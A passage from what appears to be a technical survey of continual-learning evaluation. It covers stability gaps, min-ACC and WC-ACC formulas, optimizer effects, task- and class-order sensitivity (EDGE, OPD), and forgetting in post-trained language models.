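| True-label confidence | p | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalised KL | 1 − min(−ln p, ln C) / ln C | 0.47 | 0 |

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 with replay on CIFAR-100 in five tasks and computed every measure for each class after each epoch. In 31 cases a class had exactly 0% accuracy. The middle half of these cases had confusion margins from 0.32 to 0.50 and true-label ranks from 0.60 to 0.76. Confidence and normalised KL hardly varied, with ranges of 0.00 to 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.04, so these two of the six measures are also near their minimum when accuracy is 0%.

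The remaining variation may not reflect much knowledge of the old classes. Since p was close to zero in these cases, the confusion margin was roughly 1 − p_max, so it varied mainly with the network's confidence in its wrong answers. A network that gave all 100 classes the same probability would get a perfect margin of 1.

The rank measure has a different weakness, which is that classes the network has not yet trained on can raise the score. After two of the five tasks, the network has trained on 40 of the 100 classes. If the true class ranks last among those 40 but above the other 60, its score is 1 − 39/99, or 0.61, which is within the range that Anwar and colleagues found. Ranking only the classes seen so far would remove this effect.

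They also used the measures to guide replay. Giving more weight to stored images with low log-rank scores raised final accuracy from 36.3% to 37.0%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs, and cut forgetting by 1.3 points. With three of the six measures, accuracy was slightly lower than with plain replay.

Using recent trends to choose which classes to replay worked better. With trends over ten epochs, replay guided by log rank reached 41.7%, and replay guided by accuracy reached 37.8%. With trends over three epochs, log rank still reached 41.1%, but accuracy fell to 34.8% because it changes in jumps that make short trends unreliable. The ordinary training loss did as well as log rank (41.4% with ten epochs and 41.1% with three), so the advantage comes from using a continuous signal, which researchers already have without the new measures.

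One could evaluate methods by the minimum of log rank over time, just as min-ACC takes the minimum of accuracy. This might distinguish between methods on Split-CIFAR10, where min-ACC is zero. It would show how far the true class had fallen in the ranking, but not how often the model was right, so it could only supplement the accuracy figures.

### Different formulas under the same names

Several papers print formulas for min-ACC and WC-ACC that differ from those of De Lange and colleagues. To show how much this can matter, the table applies each printed formula to the three-task run that illustrated the original measures. In that run, the lows were 40% and 30% on task 1 and 50% on task 2, and the final accuracies were 75%, 78% and 87%.

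| Formula | Readings in the minimum | min-ACC | WC-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Lange and colleagues | All readings after each earlier task ends | 40.0 | 55.7 |
| Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and van de Weijer | Also those taken while the model first learns the task | near 0 | about 29 |
| Łapacz and colleagues | Only those at later task boundaries | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| *Dynamic gain neuromodulation* | Task 1 only, with a separate minimum for each later task | 35.0 | 48.3 |

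Two of these differences are probably notation errors. If Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and van de Weijer had included each task's own training, min-ACC would be near zero, because accuracy on new classes starts there. WC-ACC could then hardly exceed 5% with 20 tasks, but they report up to 32.4% on CIFAR-100, so they most likely used the original range. Łapacz and colleagues number the models in their formula by task, but they computed their results from measurements taken after every epoch.

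The neuromodulation study's WC-ACC differs in substance from the original because it combines the first task's average minimum accuracy with that task's final accuracy instead of accuracy on the newest task. A model that stopped learning after task 1 could therefore get an excellent score, even though WC-ACC was meant to detect that failure.

*ARROW* keeps the original formulas but applies them to rescaled game scores, so its values are not comparable with accuracies.

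## Drops that occur even when all earlier data are kept

Replay methods usually store only part of the old data, but a low min-ACC is not always due to the missing data. De Lange and colleagues tested replay on Split-MNIST with memories of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images, and with a memory that kept every image seen so far. Accuracy on old tasks dropped after task switches in all four cases. Storing every image made the drop smaller and the recovery better, but it did not eliminate the stability gap.

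They suggest that a network rarely fits a very large memory perfectly, so the stored images still produce a noticeable gradient when a new task begins. The run also only approximated joint training, because the new task always had a weight of 0.3 in the loss. If all tasks counted equally, the weight would be 1/2 for the second task and 1/5 for the fifth.

### Joint training, one task at a time

Hess and colleagues removed that approximation. During task n, their network trained on all the data from the first n tasks, with the loss

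ℓ_joint = (1/n) · ℓ_new + (1 − 1/n) · ℓ_old

Incremental joint training keeps all earlier data when training on a new task, and replay methods try to imitate it with less data. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks with shared labels, accuracy on the first task still fell sharply under incremental joint training when a new task started.

The table compares joint training with replay from 100 stored images per class. On the two benchmarks with fixed labels, the limit was 100 images per class per task. All runs made several passes over the data. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

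| Benchmark | min-ACC, replay | min-ACC, joint | Final average, replay | Final average, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, 3 tasks | 83.1 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-100, shared labels, 5 tasks | 33.2 | 42.9 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes, 10 tasks | 12.4 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 8.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 28.1 |

Keeping all the data raised min-ACC by 4 to 10 points, but raised the final average by about as much. The gap between the two narrowed clearly only on CIFAR-100 with shared labels, and widened on the rotated digits and Mini-ImageNet. Most of the improvement in min-ACC therefore seems to come from the model being better overall rather than more stable.

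BiC, a replay method that corrects the bias towards new classes, almost matched joint training's min-ACC with far less data. On the ten-task version of CIFAR-100, it reached 22.3% with 100 stored images per class, compared with 22.5% for joint training. BiC used image augmentation, but the joint run did not.

Min-ACC can be far below the final average even when accuracy never dropped. In a single pass over CIFAR-100 with shared labels, joint training had a min-ACC of 35.5% and a final average of 49.8%. That difference is larger than with several passes, yet Hess and colleagues found no clear stability gap in the single-pass accuracy curves. The network had probably not finished learning each task when the next one began, and it kept improving on the old task afterwards. Its lowest accuracy on the old task could therefore have come just after the switch without any real fall. The relative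 stability-gap score avoids this problem by comparing the minimum with the accuracy before the switch.

### Two halves of the same dataset

In the experiments above, each new task brought new classes or a different kind of image. In 2024, Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also removed that difference in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*. They trained a ResNet-18 on half of a dataset, typically for 100 passes, and then continued training on both halves together. The classes and the kind of image stayed the same, and the two halves differed only in that the network had already trained on one of them many times.

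Test accuracy fell from 89% to 74% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 38% on CIFAR-100. These low points serve as min-ACC because there is only one earlier task and both tasks share a test set. Accuracy took about 3,500 to 4,500 updates, or roughly five passes over the full dataset, to return consistently above its starting level.

Kamath and colleagues also ran the second stage on CIFAR-100 without the old images, which gives a rough measure of how much removing them adds to the drop.

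| Share of images in the first task | Accuracy before | Lowest, all data kept | Lowest, new data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 38 | 20 |
| 75% | 70 | 44 | 23 |

The drops were 27 and 26 points with all the data kept, compared with 45 and 47 points without the old data, so keeping everything still left more than half of each drop. These results come from one dataset and one network, and the paper reports no variation between runs. Losing the old data would probably matter more when each task has its own classes, because the new images would contain no examples of the old classes.

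### A safe path that training does not follow

Hess and colleagues considered the possibility that the drop is unavoidable because all paths from the old weights to the new ones pass through bad weights. They thought this unlikely, because earlier research had found that a straight line often connects the solution for one task to the joint solution reached from it, with low loss on the first task all along the line. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights before and after training on the new task, the points on this line are

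θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ₁ + λ · θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

Kamath and colleagues tested such mixtures in their experiment with two halves. The loss stayed low along the whole line, but training took a path through much higher loss. Just after the switch, each update they examined improved accuracy on the batch it used, but test accuracy fell.

Hess and colleagues argue that researchers should work on how a network optimises its loss as well as on the loss itself. Better replay or a better penalty brings the loss closer to the joint loss, but even the exact joint loss produces a stability gap, so these improvements cannot be enough to remove it.

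The straight line shows that the drop is avoidable in principle, but it isn't a usable training rule, because drawing it requires θ₂, which training has not yet found at the time of the switch. Hess and colleagues tried adding GEM's gradient corrections to joint training as such a rule. The corrections left min-ACC on the rotated digits almost unchanged (86.7% and 87.5%). On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, they lowered min-ACC from 22.5% to 2.8% and the final average from 32.2% to 16.5%.

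### A different optimizer with the same data

*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* provides better evidence that changing the optimizer can help. Its method, NGM-SGD, multiplies the weights leading into a neuron by a number g, called the gain. After each update, the gain changes to

γ · g + (1 − γ) · g₀ + η · H,

where H is the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, and g₀ is the resting value of the gain. The constants γ and η set how slowly the gain decays and how strongly it responds to uncertainty. A new task makes the predictions uncertain, so the gain rises for a while and then decays. This speeds up learning, because the effective size of each update grows with g². The researchers argue that it also makes the loss on old tasks less sensitive to those larger updates.

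The experiments compared NGM-SGD with ordinary gradient descent, with and without momentum. Momentum adds a running total of earlier gradients to each update. All runs used joint training. The figures are percentages for the first task only, averaged over five runs.

| Benchmark | At boundaries, momentum | At boundaries, NGM-SGD | Minimum, momentum | Minimum, no momentum | Minimum, NGM-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
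| Split-MNIST | 99.0 | 99.0 | 72.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 52.8 | 68.7 | 79.5 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 tasks | 46.8 | 48.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 33.2 |
| Rotated digits | 95.3 | 94.9 | 84.3 | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100, shared labels, 3 tasks | 67.2 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 49.1 | 53.4 |

On Split-CIFAR10, NGM-SGD raised minimum accuracy by 27 points compared with momentum, but raised accuracy at task boundaries by only 1.2 points. Both methods used the same data and loss function, so the difference in minimum accuracy must come from optimisation.

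The boundary figure, which the paper calls final average accuracy, is the mean of the first task's accuracy at successive task boundaries. When measured only after the last task, accuracy on the first task of Split-CIFAR10 was 80.4% with momentum and 86.5% with NGM-SGD. The standard deviations were 8.2 and 6.3 points, so five runs are too few to show that NGM-SGD produced a better final model.

Using plain gradient descent without momentum accounts for 23 of the 25 points gained on Split-MNIST and 16 of the 27 on Split-CIFAR10. The size of the updates probably doesn't explain this, because a momentum of 0.9 makes steps about ten times larger in the long run, and the learning rate on these two benchmarks was ten times smaller with momentum (0.01) than without (0.1).

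The researchers also cleared the accumulated momentum at each task switch. This raised the minimum on Split-CIFAR10 from 52.8% to 70.5%, but on Split-MNIST only from 72.5% to 72.8%, probably because the harmful momentum there built up from the new task's own gradients. Clearing Adam's accumulated state lowered the minimum on Mini-ImageNet from 28.3% to 20.7%.

The tuning favoured NGM-SGD somewhat. The researchers chose its gain settings for both high accuracy and small drops, but chose the learning rates for accuracy alone. The tuning can't explain the whole advantage, because 13 of the 15 gain settings they tried on Split-CIFAR10 gave smaller relative drops than plain gradient descent.

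A method can also avoid drops by learning the new task slowly. On Split-MNIST, two simplified versions of NGM-SGD had small drops for this reason, and both learned the new digits less well. The full version had the highest final accuracy over all tasks in that comparison. The main results on the other benchmarks cover only the first task, so they do not rule out slower learning of new tasks there.

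In ordinary replay experiments, where memory is limited, a low min-ACC can result from missing data, unstable optimisation or both, and the two causes are hard to separate. When the researchers stored only 1,000 images, the lasting loss on the harder benchmarks could exceed the temporary drop.

### Reinforcement learning with continued practice

In the balancing problem that Pusch and colleagues used to study the stability gap in reinforcement learning, four numbers describe the state s of the system. In task i, the agent receives

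x_i = [T_i · s, e_i],

where T_i is a random 4 × 4 orthogonal matrix and e_i is a three-number label that identifies the task. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the measurements without changing the distances and angles between states. Only this input differs between tasks.

DQN and SAC-D chose between discrete actions in one version of the problem (CartPole), while DDPG and SAC applied a continuously adjustable force in another (InvertedPendulum). All four algorithms could learn the three tasks together, but they forgot earlier tasks when they trained only on the newest one.

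In the main experiment, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply even though the agents kept practising them. At each switch, the researchers cleared the stored experience, collected 1,000 new steps from each task so far, and resumed training on equal shares of data from every task. Each performance measurement was an average over 15 episodes.

The drops also occurred in control runs that kept the old experience, so emptying the stores is not needed to produce them. However, continued practice differs from keeping a fixed set of images because an agent collects its own experience. An agent that has become worse at a task also collects worse examples of it, which might prolong a drop.

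Pusch and colleagues tested mixtures of saved weights, which lie on straight lines like the one above. For SAC and SAC-D, performance on the first task was nearly flat along these lines, so a path with almost no drop existed, but training followed one with a larger drop.

The other two algorithms support the argument less well. For DDPG, performance also dipped along the straight lines, although less than during training. For DQN, the dips during training were no larger than those along the lines. A curved path might still avoid the dip for DQN, since a straight line is only the easiest path to test. The flat results for SAC and SAC-D are averages over 50 runs, so individual runs may have dipped.

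### Min-ACC and WC-ACC with game scores

Pusch and colleagues present their results as performance curves, whereas *ARROW* reports min-ACC and WC-ACC for agents that learn six Atari games in turn. Accuracy always lies between 0 and 100%, but an agent's return, the total reward in an episode, has no common upper limit, and its scale varies between games. The paper therefore rescales each return p to

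q = (p − p_random) / (p_single − p_random),

where p_random is the return of random play and p_single is the return of an ARROW agent trained on that game alone. The results below are medians over five runs.

| Agent | ACC | min-ACC | WC-ACC | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARROW | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| DreamerV3 | −0.03 | −0.25 | −0.14 | 2.26 |
| TES-SAC | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.19 |

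In this comparison, missing data is more likely the cause of the low minima. All three agents could store about 524,000 observations. DreamerV3 kept only the most recent ones, and each game lasted about 1.5 million frames, so by about a third of the way into a new game, its memory held nothing from earlier games. ARROW is a version of DreamerV3 that uses half of the same amount of memory for a random sample of everything seen so far.

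Rescaled returns can also fall by more than 1, unlike accuracies, and DreamerV3's forgetting is 2.26. Such large drops are possible because an agent can score far above the single-game reference, especially if that reference is barely better than random play. For example, if random play scores 100 and the reference scores 110, a return of 150 becomes a q of 5, and one such game can dominate an average over six games.

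WC-ACC can also obscure the fact that an agent has hardly learned one of the games. ARROW's WC-ACC is lower than its min-ACC, so its score on the newest game must have been lower than both. If the medians combine as they would in a single run, that score was about 0.1.

The paper tests the agents nine times per game, about 164,000 frames apart. These tests would miss most brief drops like those Pusch and colleagues found, so the low minima mainly reflect lasting losses and noise.

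Noise matters more here than for most image classifiers because returns can vary greatly between episodes, and each Atari reading comes from only 16 rollouts, or recorded stretches of play. A game's minimum is the lowest of 9 to 45 readings, depending on its position in the sequence. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, these minima will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too low. If each reading had a standard error of 0.075, an agent that always played at random level would then have a min-ACC of −0.14. TES-SAC, which hardly learned the games, has exactly that score, so its negative value doesn't necessarily mean that it played worse than at random.

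## The easiest and hardest class orders

Min-ACC and WC-ACC describe the worst moments within a single run. A method can also perform poorly throughout a run because the classes arrived in an unfavourable order, and neither measure reveals this unless someone tries other orders. Lai and colleagues argue that testing a method on a few random orders, as is usual, gives a misleading picture of it, and they propose choosing the orders deliberately.

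### Counting the orders

There are N! ways to arrange N classes in a row. Cutting the row into K tasks of M = N/K classes makes many of these arrangements equivalent, because the network trains on all the classes in a task together. Each task has M! internal arrangements that make no difference, so the number of distinct class orders is

N!/(M!)^K

For six classes in three tasks, this gives the 90 orders mentioned earlier. For 100 classes in ten tasks, it is about 10^92.

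Most of these orders differ in which classes share a task. Ten fixed tasks can arrive in 10!, or about 3.6 million, sequences, and the rest of the 10^92 orders come from grouping the classes differently. Changing the class order therefore usually changes both which classes the network learns together and when it learns them.

Papers commonly generate three orders with the random seeds 0, 42 and 1993, then report the mean and standard deviation of the final accuracy.

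### How EDGE chooses three orders

The protocol that Lai and colleagues propose, EDGE, also uses three orders, but only one of them is random. The other two are meant to be especially hard and especially easy. Building them requires only the names of the classes:

1. Turn each class name into a vector with the text encoder of CLIP, the model trained on captioned images.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors, which gives an N × N matrix.
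3. For the hard order, cluster the classes and fill the tasks so that similar classes share a task where possible. Apples and pears, for example, would go together.
4. Start with the task least similar to all the others, then repeatedly add the task least similar to those already in the sequence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with coarser and finer clusters, and keep the sequence with the lowest similarity between neighbouring tasks.
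6. For the easy order, do the opposite: spread similar classes over different tasks and place similar tasks next to each other.
7. Draw the third order at random, and train the method once on each order.

The score in step 5 is

S = K/((K−1) · N) · Σ Sim(c, c′),

summed over all pairs of classes c and c′ in neighbouring tasks. Building an order for 100 classes takes about half a second, so almost all the cost is in the training runs.

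Lai and colleagues reason that a network has to change its weights more when neighbouring tasks are dissimilar, and therefore forgets more. Over all 90 orders of six classes, accuracy did rise with similarity for most methods. The opposite result is also plausible, because putting similar classes such as apples and pears in different tasks should increase confusion between tasks. Which effect is stronger may depend on the method.

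Class names are also an imperfect guide to what images look like. On three ordinary image collections, an order built from names and one built from image features put 77% to 83% of classes in the same task. For photographs of skin lesions, the rank correlation between name similarity and image similarity was only 0.28. Replacing the names with short visual descriptions written by a language model raised it to 0.65.

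### All 90 orders of six classes

Lai and colleagues trained each method on all 90 orders of six CIFAR-100 classes, so they could check EDGE against the true extremes. The table compares the lowest and highest final accuracies, in per cent, with those from the three usual seeds and from EDGE.

| Method | Lowest, all 90 | Lowest, three random | Lowest, EDGE | Highest, all 90 | Highest, three random | Highest, EDGE |
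|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50 | 26.17 | 12.50 | 39.00 | 27.50 | 28.17 |
| DER | 16.83 | 24.17 | 26.35 | 45.50 | 34.17 | 41.33 |
| iCaRL | 36.33 | 43.00 | 38.50 | 53.33 | 43.00 | 43.33 |
| MEMO | 21.83 | 36.50 | 35.67 | 56.67 | 51.17 | 56.67 |
| L2P | 71.83 | 83.83 | 72.83 | 92.50 | 87.33 | 92.00 |
| EASE | 95.33 | 95.50 | 95.33 | 95.83 | 95.50 | 95.67 |
| RanPAC | 98.50 | 98.67 | 98.67 | 98.83 | 98.83 | 98.83 |

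The first four methods train from scratch, and the last three start from a pretrained network.

For EWC, EDGE matches the true minimum exactly, while the lowest accuracy among the three random orders is more than twice that. For DER, EDGE does worse than random sampling, with an estimate 9.5 points too high compared with 7.3 for the random orders. The EDGE figure for DER may contain an error, since 26.35% of the 600 test images would be 158.1 images.

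The random orders also rank the two methods wrongly, putting DER's minimum below EWC's when DER's is actually 4.3 points higher. EDGE ranks them correctly but overestimates the difference at almost 14 points.

Across the eleven methods that Lai and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, the estimated minimum is too high by an average of 7.4 points with random orders and 3.4 points with EDGE. This is an improvement, but every method used the same three random orders, so an unlucky choice of orders would affect all eleven comparisons. With five or six random orders, Lai and colleagues estimated the distribution of accuracies about as well as with EDGE's three.

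For some pretrained methods, class order hardly matters. RanPAC's accuracy differs by 0.33 points, or two test images, between its best and worst orders, and EASE's differs by three images. RanPAC classifies with class averages computed from pretrained features, so when a class arrives makes little difference. L2P also starts from a pretrained network, but its accuracy varies by more than 20 points, so pretraining alone doesn't make a method insensitive to order.

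Some of the low figures for methods trained from scratch are hard to interpret because random guessing among six classes scores 16.7%. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, the minima of six such methods were between 10.1% and 12.9%, all worse than guessing. This leaves little room for differences in design to appear, but Lai and colleagues take the results as a sign that the difficulty of the sequence matters more than the design of the method.

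### How many random orders are enough

The number of random class orders needed depends on whether the aim is to find a bad order or to estimate the mean. The probability that three random orders all miss the worst 5% is 0.95³, or 0.86. A 95% chance of including at least one order from the worst 5% requires 59 random orders, and the same chance for the worst 1% requires 299. Lai and colleagues are therefore right that a handful of random orders reveals little about the extremes.

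Their argument about the mean is much weaker. They conclude that estimating the mean accuracy over all orders of 100 classes, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, takes about 20,000 random orders. Apart from a negligible correction for drawing without replacement, their condition is

L ≥ ln(2|Ω|/δ) / (2ε²),

where L is the number of orders tested, |Ω| the number that exist, ε = 0.1 the tolerance and δ = 0.05 the accepted risk of error. This many orders are sufficient according to the proof, but it does not show that they are necessary. |Ω| enters because the proof divides the accepted risk among all existing orders, as if each had its own quantity to estimate. There is only one mean, so this step is unnecessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives

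L ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln 40 / 0.02 ≈ 184.4.

So 185 orders are enough for any number of classes. The figure of 20,000 is also too high by their own formula, which gives about 10,800 when |Ω| is 10^92. They used an approximation for |Ω| that omits the division by (M!)^K.

Even 185 orders is a pessimistic figure, because the calculation allows for accuracies anywhere between 0 and 100%. If all orders give accuracies within a 20-point range, the same inequality requires only eight orders.

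Under a second theorem, adding the easy and hard orders reduces the number of orders required to about 50 when their accuracies differ by 10 points. But in that case, the accuracy of every order between these extremes is already within 10 points of the mean, so one order would be enough.

Contrary to Lai and colleagues' description, the mean from uniform random sampling is unbiased, since its average over all possible draws of three orders equals the true mean. Three particular seeds can still give an unlucky result, and papers that all use those seeds repeat the same error instead of averaging it out. EDGE's mean is not guaranteed to be unbiased, because it is close to the true mean only if the easy and hard orders lie about equally far from it.

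The formula that Lai and colleagues give for the standard deviation in the usual practice divides the sum of squared deviations by three, which understates the variance by a third on average. Dividing by two corrects this. EDGE can instead overstate the standard deviation. If its extreme orders lie 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean and its random order lies at the mean, the same formula gives about twice the true value. EDGE's hard order is more useful as an example of a bad case than as one of three points in an average.

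### From six classes to a hundred

Lai and colleagues also ran both protocols on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The table shows the ranges of final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Six classes, all 90 orders | 100 classes, three random orders | 100 classes, EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50–39.00 | 13.83–14.94 | 13.79–17.22 |
| DER | 16.83–45.50 | 57.59–59.73 | 56.42–60.20 |
| iCaRL | 36.33–53.33 | 36.60–41.54 | 34.16–40.56 |
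| FOSTER | 16.00–38.33 | 48.43–51.47 | 49.21–51.23 |
| L2P | 71.83–92.50 | 82.93–84.48 | 81.67–84.62 |

L2P's accuracy varies by 20.7 points across orders of six classes, while EDGE's orders of 100 classes differ by only 3.0 points. The true range over all 10^92 orders must be at least 3.0 points, but nothing here suggests that ordinary orders of 100 classes differ by 20. The ten replay runs by van de Ven and colleagues varied by less than a point, so they also give no sign of such a large difference.

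The six-class test is also a poor guide to results on the full benchmark. DER scored at most 45.5% on six classes but over 56% on 100, although choosing among six should be far easier. Each task in the six-class test has only 1,000 training images, so a network trained from scratch probably never learned good features. The experiment shows that a few random orders can miss very bad ones and that class similarity can help find them, but it can't be used to estimate how large the difference between orders is on a 100-class benchmark.

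Better evidence comes from CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, on which Lai and colleagues compared EDGE's easy and hard orders with 600 random orders for L2P. The hard order gave 58.5%. Only six random orders were worse, the lowest at 57.55%, and none beat the easy order's 72.3%. For EASE, four of more than 400 random orders were worse than the hard order and one was better than the easy order. EDGE's hard order was therefore among roughly the worst 1% for both methods, and finding an order that bad by random sampling would take about 100 runs on average. Finding it matters little in practice for EASE, because its easy and hard orders were only about one point apart.

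EDGE does not always do this well. On the full CIFAR-100, the lowest accuracy EDGE found for FOSTER was higher than the lowest from three random orders. No one can check how close EDGE comes to the worst order of 100 classes. If accuracies followed a normal distribution, the lowest of 10^92 accuracies would be about 20 standard deviations below the mean. Real accuracies are unlikely to stay normally distributed that far out, so a low percentile is a more realistic target than the minimum.

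### Similar tasks can also make forgetting worse

Earlier work found the opposite relation between similarity and forgetting. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) changed only the order of the tasks. With six synthetic tasks, retraining with a new random seed changed average forgetting by about 0.5 percentage points, and a new order changed it significantly more.

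They then measured the distance between tasks and compared the shortest and longest paths through all of them. The longest path caused 5.6 points less forgetting than the shortest, although they had expected the shortest to cause the least because it moves between similar tasks.

For real images, where the true distance is unknown, they used

c(j, k) = g_kᵀ H_j g_k.

Here g_k is the gradient of the loss on new task k, and H_j describes the curvature of the loss on old task j. The longest path by this measure again produced less forgetting than the shortest, by 10.5 points on five CIFAR-10 tasks and 3.5 points on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. The longest path was significantly better than a random path on only one of four datasets.

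These results do not directly contradict EDGE. Bell and Lawrence trained networks to choose between two answers and used the same output for every task, so similar tasks could require opposite answers to similar images. In class-incremental learning, each class has its own output. EDGE also regroups the classes, and Lai and colleagues measured final accuracy instead of forgetting. Still, an order that is hard in one scenario may well be easy in another. The effect was smaller with ten tasks than with five, which fits the narrower ranges on 100 classes, although Bell and Lawrence changed the dataset as well as the number of tasks.

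A search that trains the models themselves depends less on such a rule. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CLDyB*, build sequences from a pool of 2,403 classes in 26 datasets. To make a candidate task, they pick one class at random and add classes whose features the current models barely separate. They group the candidates by how the models perform on them, so that the search covers different kinds of difficulty. A tree search then trains the models on sampled candidates, looks one task ahead, and chooses the task with the highest value of

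average forgetting − average learning accuracy.

Chen and colleagues can search for sequences that are hard for the specific method or group of methods under test, but either search needs many more training runs than EDGE. The search also selects which classes to include, so a low score may partly reflect classes that any model would confuse. Joint training on the same classes would show how much of the low score is due to this confusion. EDGE avoids this problem because its easy and hard orders contain the same classes.

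### Order sensitivity of individual tasks

The final average accuracy can be the same in every class order even if the accuracy on individual tasks varies. Suppose two tasks end at 90% and 50% in one order, and at 50% and 90% in the other. The average is 70% both times, but each task's accuracy changes by 40 points.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Order-robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a measure for this, order-normalized performance disparity (OPD). If P(t, r) is the final accuracy on task t in order r, then

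OPD(t) = max P(t, r) − min P(t, r), over all the orders tested.

AOPD is the mean of OPD over tasks, and MOPD is its maximum. Yoon and colleagues tested five orders of the same ten CIFAR-100 tasks, with the model choosing among ten classes in each task. Accuracy is given in per cent, and AOPD and MOPD are in percentage points.

| Method | Final accuracy | AOPD | MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per task | 63.75 | 0.98 | 2.23 |
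| EWC | 53.72 | 7.06 | 15.37 |
| Progress & Compress | 53.54 | 6.59 | 11.80 |
| Dynamically expandable network | 57.38 | 8.33 | 13.67 |
| APD | 60.74 | 1.79 | 3.43 |

The paper's own method, APD, gives each task a small set of weights on top of a shared set, and readjusts the old tasks' weights whenever the shared ones change. Task order cannot affect the separate networks, so their AOPD of about one point must be noise, and APD's 1.79 is close to the lowest value one could hope for. EWC and Progress & Compress have almost the same average accuracy, but EWC's most order-sensitive task varies by 3.6 points more.

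A method that prevents forgetting can still be sensitive to task order. Yoon and colleagues also tested Piggyback, which prevents forgetting by learning a mask for each task over a fixed network. They trained it on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pretraining the fixed network on whichever task came first. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 67.2% when that task came first and 41.2% when it came last. Features learned from house numbers were evidently a poor basis for recognising a hundred kinds of object.

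In *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually* (2022), models learned to answer questions about images. In one of the test settings, average accuracy varied little between task orders, but the standard deviation of accuracy on individual tasks, such as questions about animals or sports, was up to 30 times higher.

OPD has two weaknesses. A method that scores 10% on a task in every order has an OPD of zero, so OPD should be reported with accuracy. OPD also grows with the number of orders tested, because it is the difference between a maximum and a minimum. For normally distributed results, this difference averages 1.7 standard deviations with three orders and 2.3 with five, so OPDs from papers that tested different numbers of orders are not directly comparable. *Benchmarking Sensitivity of Continual Graph Learning for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2024) applies the same formula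 to single classes, which extends it from task order to class order.

### The lowest of many random runs

Researchers can report the minimum over random runs without a theory of what makes a class order hard. *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein, 2025) reports it alongside the average for 20 runs. In each run, the network receives requests to learn tasks and to delete three of them, and the test covers the tasks that remain. The runs differ in how they group the classes, which tasks they delete and when.

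| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, lowest run | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, lowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.7 | 36.8 | 35.4 | 21.0 |
| EWC | 74.3 | 28.6 | 56.0 | 51.8 |
| PackNet | 94.8 | 89.9 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

On CIFAR-10, EWC is 3.6 points better than plain fine-tuning on average but 8.2 points worse in its lowest run. Both methods' lowest runs are below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between a task's two classes. Only two of the five tasks remain at the end of each CIFAR-10 run, so one failed task can greatly lower the result. On CIFAR-100, where seven of ten tasks remain, EWC's lowest run is close to its average.

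On average, the lowest of 20 random runs lies at about the 5th percentile, and the lowest of three at about the 25th. The lowest score does not show why that run went badly, because the grouping, the requests and the random seed all change from run to run. Training several times on each order, as Yoon and colleagues did, helps separate the effect of the order from that of the seed.

Recent papers vary widely in how many orders they test. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses a standard order and three random ones, and *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) tests three random orders and the reverse of its standard one. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) tests 50 random sequences in each domain and finds that final performance depends strongly on the order.

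*MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical text, runs every method on the same eight orders and compares the methods order by order. This makes the comparison more precise, because an order that is hard for every method lowers all their scores together. It also gives confidence intervals for the mean, calculated by repeatedly resampling the eight results. Resampling cannot produce a result worse than the worst of the eight, so these intervals do not show how badly a method might do on an untried order.

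## What averages hide in pretrained language and robot models

By the time anyone updates a large language model, it can already do arithmetic, answer general-knowledge questions and follow instructions, and an update may damage any of these abilities. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides such updates into continual pretraining on new text, fine-tuning on examples of a task, and alignment with human preferences. The model did not learn its old abilities as an ordered list of tasks, and researchers usually check them with benchmarks. A benchmark therefore takes the place of a task, and its score is already an average over many unrelated questions.

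### Counting lost and gained answers

Remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. For this reason, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare a model's answers to the same N questions before and after a stage of training. They count two kinds of change:

- Losses: F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N
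- Gains: B = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

Accuracy changes by B − F, gains minus losses, so equal gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. One update turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, while another turns 150 right answers wrong and 150 wrong answers right. In both cases accuracy stays at 70% and BWT, the net change B − F, is zero, but after the second update the model has lost more than a fifth of its correct answers. Harmon and colleagues call B "backward transfer", which is easy to confuse with BWT.

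Multiple-choice tests complicate the count, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. They estimate the losses due to chance as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

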